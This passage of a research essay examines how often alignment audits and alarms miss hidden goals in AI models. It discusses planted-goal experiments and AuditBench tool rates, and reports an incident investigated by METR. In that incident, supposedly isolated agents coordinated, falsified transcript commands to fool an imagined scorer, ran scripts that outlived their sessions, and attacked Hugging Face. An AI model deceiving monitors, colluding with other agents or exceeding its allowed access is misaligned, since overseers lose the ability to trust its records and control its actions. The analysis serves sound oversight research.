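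δⱼ = average of (activity after training − activity before training) at token j

The differences were related to the planted objectives, even though the web text was not. When the team added δ to a model's activity while it answered ordinary questions, its answers became more like the training data. A model with a planted love of cats began writing about coffee for cat lovers when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

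The team then gave these results to an investigator agent that could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. The agent identified the broad objective in 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results identified it in 39%, even with 50 prompts. The 33 models cover only 12 objectives, and 20 of the models were trained to believe false facts, so this tests whether an agent can find out what a model was trained on more than whether it can find the model's goals.

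Using this method, Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary, broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot. They found that narrow training is so visible because its texts all share a theme, and the model can predict them better by keeping that theme active all the time. When the team mixed in one unrelated text for every ten on the theme, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5 in any setting.

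An alarm that reads a model's internal activity could therefore have a very low miss rate on planted objectives and a high one on goals that arise through ordinary training. The effect is probably smaller for an alarm that uses only the model's answers, since the traces hardly helped the agent that could only ask questions. AuditBench may show some of the same effect. Half of the conversations in its transcript distillation were ordinary, which could partly explain why the models trained on transcripts were harder to audit than the ones trained on documents.

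Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure that the model still learns the objective. The second condition matters because checks also miss a planted goal more often when the model has learned it weakly. One small Llama model lost its traces with very little mixing, but it also learned the false facts less well.

### Tests that the model recognizes

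Most planted models behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, because nobody trained them to do otherwise. A frontier model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, as Anthropic warns in a post about failures that its researchers searched for and found. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed four models in simulated scenarios. Each model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers examined whether the models could tell these tests from real use and whether they tended to do so.

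Recognizing a test causes a miss only if the model also acts differently. Suppose an alarm has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a model recognizes half of its tests and then behaves exactly as the best candidate goal predicts. The alarm stays silent in 95% of the recognized tests, so its overall miss rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 95% = 57.5%. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much, because the model will probably recognize those too.

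In July 2026, agents at OpenAI made a great effort because of a test they imagined. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, a check that OpenAI did not have in place.

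To get past this imaginary scorer, some agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found false commands or outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These falsifications were small and obvious trials, and METR saw very little reasoning about deceiving humans. But a misfit alarm relies on the recorded actions. If an agent can alter the record to suggest an acceptable goal, that goal may fit the record well even though the recorded actions never happened.

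Experimenters could measure how many misses come from agents hiding their goals by giving an agent a goal and a habit of hiding it in anything that resembles a test. They would then compare how often the misfit check misses the goal in obvious tests and in realistic ones.

### Goals that are spread thin or depend on context

Planted behaviors tend to be distinct enough to describe in a sentence. A goal that develops during ordinary training might shift thousands of decisions slightly. In the earlier example with 20 junctions, the held-out goal added an average of 3.2 departures, all at four junctions. The table compares this with a goal that spreads the same 3.2 added departures evenly over all 20 junctions, making the departure rate 26% at each.

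| Alarm | Miss rate, goal concentrated at four junctions | Miss rate, goal spread over all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more departures in any of five preset groups | 5% | 75% |
| Five or more departures in total | 31% | 38% |

The concentrated figure in the first row depends on one of the groups matching the four junctions. The alarm that does far better on the concentrated goal does far worse on the spread-out goal, so experimenters who test only concentrated goals could recommend the wrong alarm.

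Goals may also change with the situation. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model has no dangerous coherent goals but acknowledges limited misalignment that depends on context. This dependence can cause both missed detections and false alarms. If the analyst fits each context separately, a listed goal may explain the behavior in each one well enough, and the alarm misses whatever connects them. No single goal may fit when the analyst pools the contexts, so the alarm can sound even though every goal the model acts on is on the list.

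### Stronger auditors and stronger models

Better auditors lower the miss rate. AuditBench's investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools well. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, investigators got better grades when they could ask more questions, but replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference.

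But the models being audited are improving too. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that its monitoring and alignment assessment have improved since Opus 4.6. It also describes the model as much more capable than any before it, including at getting around restrictions. It is hard to say whether the auditing or the models have improved more without a test on agents whose goals are known.

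Strong auditors still make basic mistakes. METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read its transcripts. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two data sets. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have read that much material in the six days available.

And no auditor, however strong, can find a missing goal in recordings where it never led to different actions.

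### The same behavior with a different rate

AuditBench provides the most direct evidence that no single rate carries over. With the same 14 behaviors, original model and investigator, the average failure rate ranged from 49% to 78% depending on how the models were trained. Some of the gap may come from how strongly each training method planted the behavior, but applying the lowest rate to models trained with the hardest method to audit would still understate the failure rate by 29 percentage points. A frontier model's training differs from both of these methods much more than they differ from each other.

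The rate also depends heavily on the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report how often the investigator found one planted behavior, skepticism about specific AI regulations, in a model that had learned it from documents and had received the milder training against confession.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that identified the behavior |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 of 16 |
| Chat and a sparse autoencoder | 8 of 16 |
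| Chat and an activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's activity in words) | 14 of 16 |
| Chat and a second model that writes many openings for the model's answers | 15 of 16 |

The failure rate for this one behavior in this one model therefore ranges from 6% to 94%. These are failures to name the behavior. An alarm's miss rate might vary less, but it would be risky to assume so, because an alarm would rely on much the same evidence.

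Comparing rates of the same behavior across models raises a similar problem. Anthropic advises caution in comparing the failure rates in its post because its researchers often tailored scenarios to the models they were working with. Another model might fail just as often in a slightly different scenario that nobody tried.

Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which training method produces models closest in auditing difficulty to future frontier models. They recommend testing tools on many kinds of model and acknowledge that all of their own models may be too easy to audit, because each was narrowly trained to have its behavior.

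### What may carry over anyway

Failures on easy targets are the most likely to carry over. If a method can't find a behavior that experimenters planted strongly and narrowly, there is little reason to trust it to find a fainter, better hidden goal. In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which reads a model's unfinished predictions partway through its layers, helped little on any kind of model. Honesty steering made the investigator perform worse on average.

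A method's failure on planted models is a good reason to stop relying on it, but weaker evidence that it can never work. Sparse autoencoders did little on average, but they raised the success rate on the model that was skeptical of AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. A method may also do badly on planted models for a reason that doesn't apply to real ones. For example, honesty steering might work better on a model that hadn't been specially trained not to confess.

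Rankings of methods are less secure, though they held up fairly well across different models in Minder and colleagues' experiments. Giving the agent the activity differences helped on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The main exception was models that openly revealed their training anyway.

The rankings were much less consistent across training methods. AuditBench's three best tools all had a second model write the inputs, and they succeeded in 52% to 58% of runs overall, compared with about 35% for the plain versions of the same tools. But that advantage largely disappeared on the models hardest to audit. The five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did better than chat on the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but worse than chat on models trained with KTO, where they lowered it by about 3.5 points or more.

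A ranking of tools is more likely to carry over to a larger model than to one that acquired its goals differently. A frontier model differs from the test models in both ways. An auditor could reasonably use the rankings to decide which tools to try first, but should not drop a tool just because it came second on models with planted goals.

### What silence is worth

These differences matter because the miss rate determines how much an analyst can conclude from a silent alarm. Let p be the chance that the true goal is missing from the list before the analyst runs the alarm, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. After silence, the chance is

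P(missing | silence) = p · m / ( p · m + (1 − p) · (1 − f) )

If the list of goals is incomplete 20% of the time, the false-alarm rate f is 5% and the miss rate m is 60%, then the probability that a list is incomplete when the check raises no alarm is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.76), or 13.6%. The figures in the table are only illustrations, since nobody has measured m or f for a frontier model.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a missing goal after silence, if it was 20% before | The same, if it was 50% before |
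|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 17% |
| 60% | 5% | 13.6% | 39% |
| 90% | 5% | 19% | 49% |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

An analyst who measured a miss rate of 20% on planted models would conclude that there is a 5% chance of a missing goal when the alarm doesn't go off. If the alarm's true miss rate on the frontier model is 60%, that chance is 13.6%. In the example above, test recognition alone caused an error of about this size.

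In the last row, the alarm stays silent in 60% of cases whether or not a goal is missing, so silence is not evidence either way. A higher false-alarm rate on frontier models can therefore also make silence less reassuring, even though it makes silence rarer.

Running several alarms helps only if they miss for different reasons. If three independent alarms each have a 60% miss rate and none goes off, the chance of a missing goal would fall from 20% to 5.9%. But if a model recognizes the test and behaves well for all three, the second and third add almost nothing, and the chance stays close to the 13.6% left after one silent alarm.

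### How developers check their audits

A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, describes two ways to show that an alignment assessment would catch a misaligned model. One is to check whether the model can fool the tests, deliberately or not. The other is to plant misaligned behaviors in similar models and see whether the tests catch them.

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 partly takes the first approach, claiming that the model couldn't undermine the assessment and citing, among other evidence, its limited reliability on complex tasks. The report also discusses whether the model recognizes tests. An argument from inability avoids the question of whether planted goals resemble real ones, because it concerns the actual model. But it weakens as models become more capable, and it doesn't cover a goal that the tests miss even when the model isn't trying to hide it.

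For the second approach, the clearest counts from a laboratory come from Treutlein and colleagues, who tested the methods Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A human researcher correctly classified all three saboteurs and both harmless models. Guessing would get all five right only 3% of the time, so the audit can detect saboteurs like these.

The audit caught all three saboteurs, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. It flagged neither of the two harmless models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. Because the saboteurs had no training in concealment, Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to whether the audit would notice a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. That conclusion leaves open how often the audit would miss a model that hides its goal, or one whose goal the auditors hadn't thought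 of.

A developer could go further by planting many different objectives in copies of the frontier model itself, mixing the data used to plant them with ordinary training data. This would remove the difference in capability and reduce the traces of narrow training, but the objectives would still be limited to ones the experimenters had thought of.

### Inferring a motive without an answer key

The agents in the OpenAI incident had a real motive for investigators to infer. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

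GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour and labeled the motives each one expressed.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or transcripts from a private data set | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
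| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose a main motive, they chose understanding or accessing the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR concludes that the agents' main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. It also says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that it had no time to inspect the labels in detail.

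The agents received 3.7 labels each on average. With that many explanations per agent, and one of them as broad as exploration, any agent's behavior was unlikely to appear unexplained. The labels also record immediate aims, such as wanting to know about the scorer. An agent might have that aim in order to pass its own task, to help the other agents pass theirs, or because it had learned to follow other agents' requests, and any of these could lead it to join the attack.

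Some situations did separate these possibilities. A few agents set up scripts that would send information about the scorer to the others after the agent had submitted its work and shut down. This could break the agent's own scoring and brought it no benefit, so an agent that cared only about its own task should have refused. One agent removed its script after deciding that the risk to its task was too high. Others went ahead, and some wrote that they were doing it for their peers. But many of the agents that volunteered for such experiments had almost run out of time or believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose by helping. This weakens the evidence that they wanted to help.

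The natural next step would be to put the same model in new situations where the possible goals predict different actions. METR couldn't do this because the model behind about 95% of the attackers was a research model that OpenAI had deactivated and restricted after the incident. The investigation also didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain much of the behavior, but METR couldn't follow this up.

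METR checked its methods where it could. It compared its reconstructed times with exact records for 20 actions, and traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their authors to see how complete its data were. Its transcript searches missed real cases and returned false ones, even though they addressed simpler questions than what an agent wanted. A search for falsified commands found 96 transcripts but missed several known cases, including the agent that had started the main message board. Another search, for agents that had considered alerting humans, returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.

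There is also reason to expect analysts to err toward missing a goal. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol, when used as an analyst, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. An analyst like this will tend to accept the motive an agent states, so it is likely to miss a goal that the agent leaves out of its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and METR says it can't rule out that its analysts were deliberately misleading.

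METR's conclusion may still be right. The agents wrote about the scorer constantly, and much of their work makes sense only if they were trying to get past it. But the incident can't show how often this way of inferring motives goes wrong. To measure that, researchers could give agents known motives, such as collecting credentials or obeying other agents, set them the same kind of task, and have the same analysts label the transcripts without knowing which motive each agent had.
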